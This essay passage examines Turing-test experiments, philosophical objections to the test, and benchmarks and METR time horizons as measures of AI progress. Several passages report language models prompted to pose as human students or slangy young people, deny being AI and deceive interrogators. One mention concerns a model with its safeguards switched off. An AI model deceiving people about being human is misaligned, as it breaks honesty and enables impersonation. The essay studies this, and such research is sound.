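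Yet the length of the games does not explain much of the disagreement. In their own data, interrogators in the longer games were no more accurate than those in the shorter ones. For tests that compare a machine with chance, they recommend a limit of 14 to 23 minutes, which includes the 15 minutes used in Jones and Bergen's study.

The instructions to the model differed much more. The Canterbury prompt told GPT-4-Turbo to pose as a student at the university, reply formally in no more than two sentences, rarely ask questions back, and make frequent grammatical errors, which is an odd way for a student to chat. It also included an instruction to pause before answering, which a language model cannot follow by itself. Jones and Bergen used software to delay the replies. Temtsin and colleagues checked that their chatbot would deny being a bot and could keep up the pretence for ten exchanges, but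 they do not seem to have tested which prompts fooled people best, as Jones and Bergen did before their main study.

The model was also older. GPT-4o, which came after GPT-4-Turbo, lost 79% of its games in San Diego when it had no persona, so GPT-4-Turbo's heavy defeat with an unhelpful prompt is not very surprising. The setting may also have contributed, because the Canterbury interrogators faced fellow members of their university, and the San Diego undergraduates also did better than strangers on the internet. Nobody has separated these causes, though repeating the Canterbury procedure with the slangy persona and a newer model would largely do so.

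The Canterbury result does show that a capable language model doesn't automatically pass. The researchers go further and call the claims made for such models unsupported. That was a reasonable criticism of the two-party results they were answering, but it doesn't apply to the later three-party results.

### Who deserves credit for the prompt?

Marcus remarks that ChatGPT "straight from the box", without the persona, loses to ELIZA. GPT-4o did, but only by two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. GPT-4.5 without the persona scored higher than ELIZA, 36% to 23%, although the difference was not statistically significant in either group of participants. Marcus's underlying complaint still holds, because a model several generations ahead of anything at the Loebner Prize did not clearly outscore a program from the 1960s until researchers gave it a persona.

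Temtsin and colleagues had a similar objection to the 2024 study, whose persona was a terse young person who used slang, misspelled words and didn't take the game very seriously. They thought this persona strongly resembled Eugene Goostman, whose age and nationality excused his mistakes.

Jones and Bergen answer that every machine needs instructions. ELIZA's rules are instructions that Weizenbaum wrote, and a language model with no prompt would fail trivially by admitting it is an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave as the prompt instructs, and it would then pass without one. They add that superficial tricks alone can't win a three-party game, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person.

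The part about instructions is convincing, but the part about tricks is less so. A witness who writes in slang may well look more human than a real person who punctuates carefully, particularly when the interrogator sees only four replies from each. Just over a quarter of GPT-4.5's human opponents still won, but nobody knows how many would have won if the researchers had also told them what interrogators look for.

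The fifteen-minute study provides only indirect evidence about the prompt. Jones and Bergen had selected the persona before GPT-5 existed, and it still worked, so the prompt does not suit just one model. But people wrote it. Bergen said in a UC San Diego statement that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves what that takes. The result therefore reflects both the model and the prompt. The 36% is the relevant figure for what the model would do unprompted, while the 73% is more relevant to the risk of impersonation, since impostors can also write prompts.

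### Would better interrogators do better?

Turing wanted interrogators who were not experts on machines, so a test with trained judges is stricter than the one he described, though it would still be useful to know whether they would succeed. Jones and Bergen found no consistent sign that people who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were better at spotting them. But the participants were ordinary people who rated their own knowledge, so this is weak evidence about how well specialists would do.

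Some anecdotes point the other way. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *large language models pass the turing test*, one commenter describes trying the public version of the game and asking both witnesses, "Hi, how many words are there in this sentence?" One said eight and repeated the mistake when challenged. The other correctly said nine and was puzzled by the challenge. The commenter identified the human in two questions but could not tell which model was playing.

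Better evidence comes from *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026). The researchers collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems, and ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. Some of the AI systems are old because the project began years earlier. A preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), first appeared in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT.

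These tests are "Turing-like" because in nearly all of them the judge asked no questions. A judge saw a finished piece of work, such as a photo caption, a word association or a conversation, and decided whether a person or a machine had produced it. Three of the six tasks concerned vision, and one even asked judges to tell human eye movements from simulated ones. The researchers summarised each task in a single number:

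detectability = ½ × (share of human responses judged human + share of machine responses judged machine)

A score of 1 means judges are always right, and 0.5 means they do no better than guessing. In the conversation task, judges recognised 66% of the human contributions and 47% of the machine ones, for a score of 0.57. The formula is useful because the 47% figure is misleading by itself. Machines passed as human the other 53% of the time partly because the judges tended to call everything human.

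Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, also gave the language tasks to 33 AI experts. The experts were better than other judges at recognising machine responses, but no better at recognising human ones. The researchers tried training ordinary judges too, telling them after each practice trial whether they had been right. These judges' scores rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance.

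Simple computer programs were better than people at recognising machine-written text in some tests. The researchers trained a standard statistical classifier on examples of human and machine text, and it recognised 83% of machine-written captions, compared with 46% for human judges. The chatbot Blenderbot was the easiest for the classifier to detect in conversation but the hardest for human judges, so the two were evidently relying on different features of the text. The comparison is a bit unfair to people, because the classifier had more training examples than the judges did. When it had the same number, people did better than the classifier on captions and equally well on conversation.

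The researchers then built a phone app that let a judge question a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo together. The judges were right every time, but there were only ten such conversations, according to a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026, *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей*). Judges who were guessing would be very unlikely to get all ten right, but the result is compatible with a true accuracy of about 75%.

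GPT-3.5 had also given itself away by refusing sensitive questions on the grounds that it was an AI program. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 28 people and a version of Meta's Llama 3 that had its safeguards switched off, judges no longer identified the machine every time. This suggests that some early failures had little to do with a model's conversational ability. Developers train commercial chatbots to say that they are AI, and a chatbot that says so fails the test immediately. Judges detected Llama 3 more often as the number of exchanges increased, which fits the hint in Jones and Bergen's data that time helps the interrogator.

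None of these experiments had trained specialists talk live with a recent model that had a well-chosen persona, and the outcome of such a test is hard to predict. The experts had a modest advantage when reading finished text, but a specialist who could also try jailbreaks and strange questions might do much better.

### Other languages, voices and faces

Researchers have since taken the test beyond American English. *Cultural Competence in Context* reports that a language model from OpenAI passed a three-party test in Finnish in May 2026. Sixty-six people registered, and more than four fifths of them already used language models. Each participant was both judge and respondent at the same time, and had to ask at least three questions before giving a final verdict. Models may do less well in group discussions. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes discussions among 17 people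 and 19 language models in which everyone judged everyone else, and found that people "sometimes" mistook the models for humans.

Machines are still easier to identify from speech than from text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified 73% of spoken dialogues correctly, and 84% of those between a person and a machine. Nine AI models acting as judges averaged 45%, and the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Several of these models classified nearly everything as human. AI judges are therefore not reliably better than people, despite the classifier's success with captions. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) turns 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's conversations into a standard test for such judges.

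Video systems may be catching up. In October 2026 the San Francisco company Tavus announced that 26 of 54 people (48%) had taken its new system for a real person after a one-minute video call, compared with 2.4% for its previous system. The company called this the first pass of a "video Turing test", according to a Chinese news report, *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真* (张, 2026). The increase is striking, but the company ran the test itself, and the callers had no real person to compare the system with. It is hard to say how close 48% is to a pass without knowing how often they would have accepted a real person on the same kind of call.

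## What does passing show about a machine's abilities?

GPT-4.5's wins in five-minute games showed that it could convince strangers in a short typed conversation that it was human. Whether they also showed intelligence depends on whether an unintelligent machine could have done the same. Philosophers were arguing about that decades before any machine passed the test.

### Why a pass might count as evidence

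The main reason to take a pass seriously is that the interrogator can ask anything. A geography exam tests only geography, but the interrogator in a Turing test can ask for a joke, then ask why it is funny, then ask for a version about dentists. Nobody can write answers to all such questions in advance, so a machine that keeps answering well presumably has some general ability to work them out. The interrogator also knows that one partner is a machine and tries to identify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that passing under these conditions is much harder than impressing casual users, as ELIZA did.

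Some philosophers have read Turing as defining intelligence as the ability to pass the Turing test. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block objected that this definition treats a measuring instrument as infallible. Under it, nobody could sensibly ask whether a machine that passed was really intelligent, or whether one that failed did so for a reason unrelated to intelligence.

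James Moor had already proposed a more modest reading in *An analysis of the turing test* (1976). He treated a pass as inductive evidence, which later observations can overturn. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes him as holding that a rigorous pass would give us "sufficient good evidence to infer that the machine was intelligent". We would withdraw that conclusion if we then found a person operating the machine by remote control. Moor still defended this view in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (2001), although he thought the Loebner contest of 2000 had refuted Turing's forecast.

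The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that Moor seems to have had a single decisive test in mind, which an unintelligent machine might pass by luck. The more often the test is repeated, the less likely such a machine is to pass every time by luck. On the inductive reading, a pass is strong evidence of intelligence if unintelligent machines would hardly ever pass. The most damaging objection would therefore be a believable example of an unintelligent machine that could pass.

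### A machine that looks up its answers

Block's example is a machine that could converse for an hour without saying anything silly, yet he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and store those in which the second person's replies make sense, which requires a very large memory. To make the replies convincing, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. After the interrogator's next message, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth. It continues this way until the hour ends.

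Block argues that this complaint does not apply to every machine people build. If engineers give a machine ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as children's intelligence is their own. But when the look-up machine makes a clever pun, a programmer has already thought of that pun for that exact point in the conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so that he plays brilliantly without being any good at chess.

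The usual reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself estimates that an hour's test would require about 10^1500 stored conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Stuart Shieber turned the problem round in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) and calculated how long a conversation the largest possible memory could support. People speak about 200 words a minute, and he puts the information in each word at about 5 bits, which makes 16.7 bits a second. Each extra second therefore multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000, and the limit is

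longest conversation in seconds = log₂(storage in bits) ÷ 16.7

Shieber generously assumes a memory the size of the universe that holds one bit in every Planck volume, a region about 10^−35 metres across. It would run out after 37 seconds. A universe with ten times the radius would add only 0.6 seconds. Allowing time for signals to cross the memory cuts the limit to 27 seconds. A machine a mile in radius with a more realistic storage density would last less than six seconds.

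Typing is slower than speech, so a short typed game needs a smaller table, but the table would still be far too large to build. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, the interrogator sent each witness about four messages. If each message had ten words, the four together would contain about 200 bits, which allows about 10^60 different sequences, far more than the roughly 10^50 atoms in the Earth.

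Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence meant the capacity to give sensible replies, even an imaginary machine that had this capacity without intelligence would refute the definition. He is right about that, but the argument does little to weaken Moor's view, because a machine that nobody can build does not make it more likely that a real machine passed without intelligence. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, tries to reconcile the two attitudes in much the same way. He accepts that a pass cannot logically prove intelligence, as philosophers say, but holds that it would still be very strange to dismiss a machine that really passed.

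Block also suggests a more practical machine, with a modest store of conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's. It would only need to do as well as ordinary people, who get bored, misread questions and ramble. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), the computer scientist Drew McDermott excludes such machines from the debate by insisting that the table be exhaustive and not rely on "some vaguely imagined set of tricks". That keeps tricks out of the thought experiment, but real contests have no such rule, and Eugene Goostman was close to what Block described. Only long games with persistent interrogators can rule out tricks, so the physical limits on memory don't show that a five-minute pass requires intelligence.

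Unlike Block's table, a language model has to compute most of its replies. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up less than 10^13 bits at the usual precision. It can repeat passages it has memorised, but it has far too little room to store a reply to every conversation. Block thought that intelligence required a certain "richness" of information processing, but admitted he could not say much about what that was, so we can't use his argument to determine whether language models have enough of it.

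### Does the test detect human experience?

The psychologist Robert French thought that passing the Turing test would prove intelligence, but that the test was nearly useless because only a machine with human experience could pass. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he imagines an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there cannot agree on a definition of flight, so they count something as flying only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. This correctly rules out bullets and soap bubbles, but it also rules out helicopters, jets and bats, so it tests only for flying like a local seagull.

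French thinks the Turing test has the same fault because some questions reveal associations that people acquire by living. He would ask both partners to rate, from 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. Most English speakers find the first awful, perhaps because it faintly suggests "ugh" and "blob", and the second rather sweet, because it also suggests "snugly" and "cuddly". A machine cannot look the words up, since French invented them. He would also ask questions that use everyday words, such as how good dry leaves are as hiding places. The interrogator asks a group of people fifty to a hundred such questions beforehand, then picks as the human the partner whose ratings are closer to the group's average.

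French saw no way to ban these questions, because any question about jokes, analogies or poetry depends on the same associations. He thought they would expose even a being exactly like us except that its eyes were on its knees, since it would experience riding a bicycle or wearing long trousers differently.

In 2001 Peter Turney claimed that a simple program could give human-like answers to French's questions by counting how often words occurred near each other in 350 million web pages. French replied, in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, that the program failed even on simple examples because it ignored how the words in a question were related, and that a clever interrogator would catch it anyway. He may well have been right about that program, but language models, which also learn from patterns in text using far more elaborate methods,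 have now passed Turing tests without any physical experience, such as falling off a bicycle.

This counts against French's prediction but doesn't quite refute it, because Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk and none had a table of other people's ratings. French would also expect a more rigorous test to catch the models, but I'm not confident it would, since a current model would almost certainly recognise "Flugblogs" as a bad name for a cereal. His scoring rule also has a weakness. Individual people differ from the average, so a machine that had learnt the average answers would look more typical than the real human and win.

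French's objection also doesn't count against a pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a machine with distinctively human intelligence still has intelligence. His objection does give us a reason to ignore failures, because an intelligent machine might fail for lack of a human childhood. But if he was wrong about how much a machine can learn from text alone, we also lose his reason for thinking that a pass must reveal something deep.

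### Machines built to pass

Some people who worry about AI raise a different problem, based on Campbell's law. Under this law, the more people rely on a measure to make decisions, the more they distort it. If engineers who had never heard of the Turing test built a system to track rats across a city, and it passed the test, that would be very good evidence of intelligence, because they hadn't designed it for conversation. The same result is much less impressive from a program built to pass, since its makers may have given it only the skills the test rewards. Such a program might offer plans that sound sensible but don't work.

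As designers get more machines that lack intelligence through the test, a pass becomes weaker evidence of intelligence, even though the questions and the pass mark stay the same. The driving test with a fixed route had the same weakness.

One remedy is to keep changing the test and to examine systems on tasks their designers did not prepare for, such as asking a chatbot to do calculus. A defender of Turing can reply that his test already allows this, because the interrogator can ask about calculus at any time. But that only helps if interrogators ask such questions, and most of them asked about the witness's day.

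Language models fall between the rat-tracker and the contest chatbot. Their developers did not build them to pass the Turing test, and even train commercial models to admit to being AI. But a model's basic training consists of predicting text that people wrote, which is very close to practising for an imitation game, and researchers then chose a persona that worked. A pass by a language model is therefore considerably less surprising than a pass by a rat-tracker. These models can do more than chat, as some feared a machine that passed might not, but we know that from their mathematics, programming and other work, which were not part of the Turing test.

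### When judges miss the difference

A machine can also pass because the judges are poor. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Qiwei Zhao and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a judge might fail to tell a machine's text from a person's. The texts may contain no difference to find, which they call a failure of encoding, or the judge may miss a difference that is there, which they call a failure of readout. A better judge would catch the machine only in the second case.

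The researchers used eight short stories about lies, irony and misunderstandings, each followed by a question about what a character meant or thought. They collected written answers from people and from two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, and kept only the correct ones so that judges could not use mistakes to tell people from models. Each judge saw a story with one human answer and one AI answer and had to pick either the AI answer or the human one. Each of the 3,824 human judges made one decision. The models also acted as judges, each on answers from its own generation.

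Zhao and colleagues measured success with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"), which shows how well a judge separates two sources regardless of any habit of choosing the first answer or the second:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often judges say "first" when the answer they are looking for comes first, and the false-alarm rate is how often they say "first" when it comes second. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Judges who guess have equal rates and a d′ of 0. Judges with 84% hits and 16% false alarms have a d′ of about 2. A negative d′ means that judges tend to choose the wrong answer.

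| Author of AI answers | Judge | d′ when finding the AI answer | d′ when finding the human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | People | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| GPT-5 | People | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

These scores mean that human judges of GPT-5's answers were right about 65% of the time when looking for the AI and 55% when looking for the human. Finding either answer identifies the other, so the two tasks are logically the same, and people must have been looking for different things in each. As a judge, GPT-5 was right roughly 85 to 90% of the time. Its score was also close to the maximum the study could record, which was about 2.6 because only four judges saw each pair in each order.

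The researchers then trained a simple statistical classifier on features such as length, punctuation, repetition and typing errors. It was 98.3% accurate with GPT-4's answers and 92.5% accurate with GPT-5's. GPT-5's writing was therefore somewhat closer to people's, but most of the difference remained, and human judges were missing it. Many still treated long answers as a sign of AI, which had worked for GPT-4. But GPT-5's answers were not longer than people's, and its denser punctuation and lack of typos were better clues. People who often used chatbots were better at identifying GPT-5's answers and relied more on the better clues.

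This is good evidence that a failure to spot AI text can be the judge's fault. It doesn't show that the same happened in the live Turing tests, because these judges compared finished answers and couldn't ask questions. GPT-5 also had no instruction to write like a person. Telling it to make typos and use fewer commas might remove much of what the classifier detected, and a persona prompt that calls for casual slang does something similar.

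The kind of clue a judge uses also matters. Every answer in the study showed a correct understanding of the story, so a judge who noticed the punctuation could tell who had written an answer but not who understood more. An unskilled judge can pass a machine with many gaps in its intelligence, but a skilled judge can also identify a machine without finding any gaps.

### Humanlikeness or intelligence?

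Benjamin Bergen, who ran the San Diego experiments with Cameron Jones, makes a similar point in the UC San Diego statement. He says that AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, so the test no longer reveals much about brainpower: "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness." He adds that the models won partly by making mistakes as a person would, whereas he thinks Turing had skills in mathematics and logic in mind.

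The win rates support him. GPT-4.5's win rate doubled when its instructions gave it a persona, which cannot have made it better at reasoning. Without a persona, GPT-4o scored about the same as ELIZA. A useful measure of intelligence would have separated them, because GPT-4o can write working computer programs and ELIZA can only rearrange sentences.

A machine also seems to need a certain level of ability to pass at all, and above that level its score seems to depend mainly on how human it appears. Using a persona prompt takes a good deal of ability with language, because the machine has to understand a description of a character, work out how that character would answer unexpected questions, and stay consistent for up to fifteen minutes. A persona prompt would not help ELIZA, which could not follow it. This would also explain Bergen's "increasingly", since programs used to fail because they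 could not hold a sensible conversation, and now that many can, the result depends on their manner.

### Has general intelligence arrived?

Four other academics at the same university reach a much bolder conclusion. In the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models already have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning the kind of broad competence people have. One of the four, Leon Bergen, is a different person from Benjamin Bergen.

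Erika Johnson explains their reasoning in an article for the university. They look for breadth across subjects and depth within them. They do not require perfection or mastery of everything, since no person has either, and they do not require a human way of thinking or a body. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

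They then sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest, which they name after the Turing test, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. They concluded in February 2026 that leading models met the first two levels, and that this was enough to call the models intelligent because we don't expect ordinary people to reach the third before we call them intelligent.

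In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, the pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that the comparison with people is unfair. In his view, understanding is the only explanation we have for intelligent behaviour in people, whereas we know that language models work by predicting the next piece of text, which explains their behaviour without any need for understanding. He would accept AGI only if a system's behaviour went beyond what its known mechanism could explain.

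Like Block, Vannacci is right to care about what happens inside the machine, but his standard is too strict. If we fully understood the brain, we could explain everything people do by its mechanism, and we wouldn't conclude that they had never been intelligent. "It predicts text" also describes what developers trained a model to do, but not how the model does it. A model might predict the next line of a proof by copying a similar proof or by working out the mathematics, which are very different abilities. In Johnson's article, Leon Bergen concedes that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

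Gary Marcus disputes the claim on different grounds. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, he argues that success on individual and often well-known tasks is not general intelligence, and that Chen and colleagues reach their conclusion by changing what AGI means. The term originally referred to robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments. Part of this dispute is about the definition of AGI, which no experiment will settle. The rest is about how well the models cope with unfamiliar situations. A few minutes of small talk provide very little evidence about that, so someone who finds the olympiad medals unconvincing has no reason to be persuaded by GPT-4.5's 73%.

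## What do benchmarks show about the pace of AI progress?

Passing the Turing test is also poor evidence of how fast AI is improving. Calculating a rate requires at least two measurements in even units, and a pass provides only one date. That date depends partly on which prompts researchers happened to try. GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 with a persona prompt but lost most of its games without one. If Jones and Bergen hadn't tried personas, the first three-party pass would have come later, even with the same technology.

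Turing test win rates don't help much in measuring the pace of AI progress either. GPT-4o won 21% of its games, while ELIZA, a program almost sixty years older, won 23%. Researchers have other tests with clearer scores, and some of them were meant to replace the Turing test.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), by Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, proposed a test meant to be impossible for a program to pass through trickery. It uses short questions about pronouns. For example, if a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, what is too big? The answer is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", the answer is the suitcase. People answer at once because they know how containers work. A program that only counts which words occur together should be unable to tell which answer is right, since the two sentences are almost identical.

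The test needs no judges, and a program can't avoid the questions by changing the subject or pretending to be a thirteen-year-old. Its designers thought a machine that answered a series of these questions correctly would very probably be thinking as people do.

At a 2016 contest on working out what pronouns refer to, the best program got 58% of the questions right, not far above guessing. By 2019 language models were scoring about 90%, close to human performance. One of these models had first been trained on WinoGrande, a far larger collection of similar questions. It scored only 79% on WinoGrande's own test questions, while people scored 94%.

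In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), Davis, Morgenstern, Vid Kocijan and others accepted that machines had beaten the test but denied that this meant machines had common sense. Some of the questions had been too easy. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" removed. People remove fallen trees and repair roofs, so the word "removed" gives away the answer. The scoring was also lenient. A program that guesses gets half the points when each question is marked separately, but only a quarter when it must answer both versions of a question correctly to earn a point. Scores fell considerably when other researchers marked the test the stricter way.

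The rise in scores from 58% to 90% in three years exaggerated the growth of common sense, and the test's designers had misjudged what a high score would mean. But the timing of the rise was informative. The models that beat the test were early relatives of the ones behind today's chatbots, and their sudden improvement was a sign that this approach to language had started to work.

### Why percentage points are not a speed

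The same pattern has since appeared on two much harder tests. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from experts, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, covers many academic subjects. The table gives the best score near each test's launch and a recent score. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported the recent FrontierMath score, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic published the recent Humanity's Last Exam score, for its own Claude Fable 5.2.

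| Test | Early score | Recent score | Points per month | Log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 6.6 | 0.47 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2% (November 2026) | 3.0 | 0.16 |

The last column uses a different unit for the same scores. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

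log-odds = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

Tier 4 scores rose about twice as fast as scores on the exam in percentage points, and three times as fast in log-odds. Neither figure is the true ratio, because a point on one test may not represent as much ability as a point on the other, or even as much as the next point on the same test. The last few questions on a test may be far harder than the first few. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) compares this to school exams. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than someone who scores 4, but it wouldn't make sense to call them 50% better.

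The scores in each pair aren't quite comparable, either. Epoch AI revised Tier 4 between the two dates, and Claude Fable 5.2 could use tools on the exam, whereas the models of early 2025 answered without them. These differences prevent us from calculating a rate of improvement, but they don't cast doubt on the improvement itself, since the rises are far larger than tools or revisions could plausibly explain.

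Tier 4 can no longer measure progress, because a perfect model would score only 2.4 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. Such a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best systems score too high for it to distinguish between them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) describes an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. Saturation was only a little less common among new benchmarks, at 42.9% for those less than two years old compared with 54.5% for those more than five years old.

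A steep rise in scores on a new benchmark doesn't prove that AI progress has sped up, just as flat scores near the top of a saturated one don't prove that it has stalled. Designers aim new tests just beyond the reach of current models, because a test that every model passes or fails is useless for comparing them. Scores on a new benchmark therefore tend to start near zero and rise quickly, even if the models are improving no faster than before.

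Developers can also raise a score without improving the system much. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives two examples. OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, kept the partnership secret until it announced its o3 model, and had only a verbal agreement with Epoch AI not to train on the problems. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that Meta's team had "fudged a little bit" by using different versions of Llama 4 for different benchmarks. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users. One of the simplest is that developers can keep rerunning a public test and adjusting a model until its score goes up.

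### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to avoid the problem of units by measuring a task's difficulty as the time it takes people. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. This differs from how long the system runs, because AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

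METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR starts with self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark. It pays skilled professionals to do them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. The AI system then attempts every task six times, and reviewers check the runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the AI system's chance of success from the human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

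Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log-odds of success = *α* − *β* × log₂(human time)

Here *α* is the system's ability, and *β* is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. Log-odds are zero when the chance of success is 50%, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power *α*/*β*. Suppose *α* is 3, *β* is 0.6 and time is in minutes. The 50% horizon is 2⁵, or 32 minutes, but the 80% horizon is only about 6 minutes. If the next model has an *α* of 3.6 and the same *β*, its 50% horizon is 64 minutes. Every further 0.6 doubles it again, so a steady rise in *α* appears on the chart as exponential growth in the horizon.

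METR's original suite of tasks gave a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole period since 2019 and 165 days for models released since 2023. When METR (2026) switched to a larger suite in January, the first estimate barely changed, but the second fell to about 131 days. The models were largely the same, so the choice of tasks can change the estimated doubling time by about a month, although the newer estimate was within the older one's uncertainty range.

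| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

The last value comes from METR's November 2026 update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the update from a report in The Information. The accompanying doubling time is 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled about four times in the thirteen months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. That is slightly over three months per doubling, though the two models' horizons come from different sets of tasks.

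A public forecast slightly above the trend also soon looked too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted the longest time horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra guessed 24, and gave only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40, the length of a work week. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in March Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

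### How exact is a time horizon?

The individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the January suite had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. In May METR added a warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks. The November update adds longer tasks, but the problem remains. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measuring these abilities is becoming more difficult.

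The human times are uncertain too. Typically only about four people attempted each task. For 29% of the tasks METR had no usable human times and used an expert's estimate instead, and Cotra notes that this happened more often with the long tasks. In November 2026 ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, re-ran METR's analysis with these uncertainties included. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that makes every task look twice as long, for example, doubles every horizon without changing the growth rate.

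Errors in the estimated task lengths would distort the measured growth rate only if they differed between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, who would finish them faster and so make them look shorter than they are. If so, the recent horizons would be too low relative to the early ones, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

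Nguyen and Fithian found a different distortion. They used the data to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line. The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for AI than one of a few minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models that followed GPT-4 crossed this range, so part of the rapid growth in their horizons required little improvement in ability. The later growth, from two hours to a week, is outside this range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

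The 50% success rate used to define a time horizon is an average across tasks. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a model with a two-hour horizon may still fail some two-hour tasks after several attempts.

### One number from many tests

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks without measuring human time at all. The model behind it is

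score = σ(*a* × (*C* − *D*))

*C* is the capability of the AI model, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark, *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. If *a* is 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. Epoch AI collects scores from many models on many benchmarks and finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit them all. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they test, the index can compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Saturation matters less because harder benchmarks can still separate models that score near the maximum on easier ones.

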